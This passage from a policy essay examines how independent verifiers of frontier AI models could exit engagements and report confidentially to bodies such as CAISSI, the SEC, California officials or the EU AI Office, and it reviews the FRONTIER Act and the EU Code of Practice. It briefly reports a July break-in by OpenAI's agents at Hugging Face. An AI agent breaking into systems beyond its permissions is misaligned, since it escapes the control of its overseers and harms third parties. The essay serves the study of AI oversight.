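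The verifier should first check whether other evidence would be enough. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power, and found that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. But access was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had replaced a model's real response with its response to a different input. None of their three tasks involved biological weapons, so the study does not settle what this verifier needs. Suppose the verifier concludes that no other evidence would be enough. It takes the refusal to the board committee on day 6, the committee supports management on day 8, and the verifier leaves that day.

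| Business day | With the auditors' deadlines | With shorter deadlines in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The developer refuses access | The developer refuses access |
| 6 | The verifier goes to the board committee | The verifier goes to the board committee |
| 8 | The committee supports management, and the verifier leaves | The committee supports management, and the verifier leaves |
| 9 | | Last day for the developer's notice, the verifier's statement and the confidential report |
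| 12 | Last day for the developer's notice | |
| 14 | Launch | Launch |
| 22 | Last day for filing the verifier's letter | |

If the developer follows the auditors' rules, it has four business days to announce the departure and up to ten more to file the verifier's letter. Customers could start using the model on day 14 with only the developer's account of the departure, and read the verifier's letter eight business days later.

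If the verifier leaves on day *d*, the notice may come as late as day *d* + 4 and the letter as late as day *d* + 14. To guarantee the notice by day 13, the verifier must leave by day 9. If the committee takes until day 10 to decide, even the notice may not appear until launch day. No departure date after the engagement starts would guarantee the letter before launch.

If the deadline for all three documents is one business day, the public and the authority learn of the exit on day 9. That leaves five business days before the launch, which is enough time for the authority to question the developer and for customers to decide whether to wait, but not for a full investigation.

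The developer could still get around the shorter deadlines by refusing access later. If it refused on day 11 and everyone took the same time as before, the statement would appear on day 15. The contract should therefore set a date by which the developer must provide each kind of access, and treat a missed date as a refusal. It should also require five business days' notice of any launch or change to the launch date. If a dispute is still open on launch day, the verifier should be free to publish one sentence stating that its work is incomplete and that it has given no opinion.

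Two days should be enough for the board committee to settle this dispute, which is over missing evidence. The committee only has to decide whether to provide the access, and the verifier knows whether it received it. A developer might reasonably object that a committee cannot settle a technical dispute that quickly, and the New York City Bar made a similar point about the SEC's two-day filing deadline for lawyers' withdrawals. A disagreement about what the test results mean does deserve more time, perhaps with a second reviewer, and the verifier could use the one-sentence statement if the developer launched before it was resolved.

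### Who could receive the confidential reasons

The recipient of an exit signal has to be able to understand a technical report and be free to act on it. No American body clearly meets both conditions.

The obvious candidate to receive a verifier's report is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests frontier models under agreements with developers, so its staff could understand the report. Its independence from the White House is doubtful. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national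 cyber director. According to The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

In November, the Associated Press gave a similar account in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), published by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they came from different news organisations and broadly agree. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

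CAISSI has other weaknesses. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. A verifier that sends CAISSI its reasons might never learn whether anyone read them.

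Some people told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Being closer might also help an urgent warning reach someone powerful sooner. But the White House negotiated the accord with the same companies and promotes American leadership in AI, so it has political reasons to play down a warning about one of them. Critics quoted by the AP fear that somebody could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry.

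The SEC has stronger legal powers and long experience with confidential reports from auditors. It is formally an independent commission, although the president appoints its members and chooses its chair. It would be a good recipient if a developer had misled investors about outside testing, but it has no special expertise in AI and no general authority over dangerous models.

State officials do not answer to the White House. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, and the state's elected attorney general enforces the law. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that developers did not have to report even the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the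 break-in, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A refusal to give a verifier access would fit the law's definition of an incident even less.

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, is a recipient with more relevant powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine its developer. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The AI Office also has a confidential channel for people who learn of a breach through their work with a developer.

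The AI Office, however, is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, and the Commission also wants to attract AI investment and has to manage trade relations with Washington. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a formal alert about a model that poses systemic risks, but the panel cannot restrict the model. Still, the office is further removed than CAISI from the American officials who deal with these companies.

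A developer can also keep a model out of the AI Office's reach by not selling it in Europe, and some powerful models have gone first to selected American organisations. The developer might object that sending biological or cybersecurity findings abroad could break export controls. The verifier should send the AI Office its reasons for leaving but hold back the technical results, at least until a lawyer has checked.

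For now, it is probably best to name two recipients, at least one of them outside the American federal government. For a model sold in Europe, these could be CAISI and the AI Office. For a model available only in the United States, the second could be California's attorney general. Neither CAISI nor a state attorney general has a clear duty to act on such a report, so the contract should also require that a copy go to the developer's independent board committee, so that the directors could not later claim they hadn't been told.

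### Proposed rules for auditors and evaluators

Individual verifiers will struggle to win these terms if developers can hire someone less demanding. Common standards would help, but current proposals cover completed reports much more thoroughly than engagements that break down.

Besides standardised terms of engagement, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. An attestation written this way could lapse when the developer changed the model, so the verifier would not need to disaffirm it. Their proposed "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB with power to revoke accreditation, would be well placed to receive a verifier's confidential reasons for leaving. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors and companies to share unredacted reports with boards, executives and in some cases regulators.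 But none of the eight next steps in their executive summary deals with an auditor that resigns.

The AI Evaluator Forum published the AEF-1 standard, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", in December 2025 (cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). SecureBio, an evaluator that follows the standard and tests models for biological risk, does not let developers redact its results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. If all the main evaluators adopted a shared standard with exit terms, a developer could not avoid those terms by going to a different one.

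Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships before work begins and undergo independent quality review. She also wants reports to state their scope and limitations clearly. These requirements are sensible even if firms like hers would profit from them. But a verifier that leaves in the second week may never write a report, so it would have no place to state the limitations.

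The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill numbered H.R. 9925. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" for continuing assessment. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and that it had gone no further by September.

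The bill would solve several problems that an NDA creates. The verifier would send each report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not stop an unfavorable report from reaching the government. The report would have to describe any material limit on access. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that officials thought were too broad.

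It also contains something close to a duty to disaffirm. If the verifier determines that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, or that the developer's earlier account of its corrective actions has become inaccurate or materially misleading, it would have seven days to send both parties a supplemental report explaining why. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's deployment.

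But the bill has no provision for a verifier that resigns, or that the developer dismisses or replaces. The developer must retain a licensed verifier, but it need not announce a change or explain why the previous one left. It must name the current verifier in a report to the Under Secretary after each assessment, but assessments may be up to six months apart, so the government could learn of a change long after it happened. The bill also does not specify whether a dismissed verifier must still correct its earlier findings.

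A verifier working under this bill should therefore report before it resigns. It may decide how often to report, so in the day 14 example it could send the Under Secretary a report on day 8 describing the refused access, and then resign. The public might still have to wait until after the launch, because the developer would have 30 days to publish. The verifier would also have a strong reason to put its objection in writing, because it can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards. The exception is if it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

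The bill gives verifiers immunity from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk that materialises. As worded, the immunity would not cover a developer's suit for breach of confidentiality. A verifier sued over a report could presumably argue that the bill required it, but it would have no such defence for a public statement about its resignation.

The same bill would require a wider group of developers to commission a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If the auditor left before delivering the report, the developer would have nothing to publish, but it would still have to find someone else to complete the audit.

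The bill's recipient would also not be especially independent, since the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). State attorneys general could opt in to receive the verifiers' reports, which would make it harder for the federal government to ignore one. In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in this field. The summary describes this clause as aimed at laws such as California's SB 53.

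An earlier discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, June's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, had a subtitle on transparency, verification and whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Industry resisted the June draft's audit provisions, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime". A rule on departures would add little to that burden. One more sentence in the bill could require both parties to notify the Under Secretary within one business day of an engagement ending and to give a reason from a fixed list.

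The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluators to test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer's report to the AI Office should include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If no evaluator took part, the developer has to justify that.

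The chapter has no rule for an evaluator that starts work and then leaves. If the verifier in the example resigned on day 8, the developer would have no evaluator's report to attach and would have to find another evaluator or rely on one of the exceptions. The code would not expressly require the developer to tell the AI Office about the resignation. The AI Office could close much of this gap without new legislation by asking every developer to list the evaluators it engaged for a model and explain why any of them produced no report.
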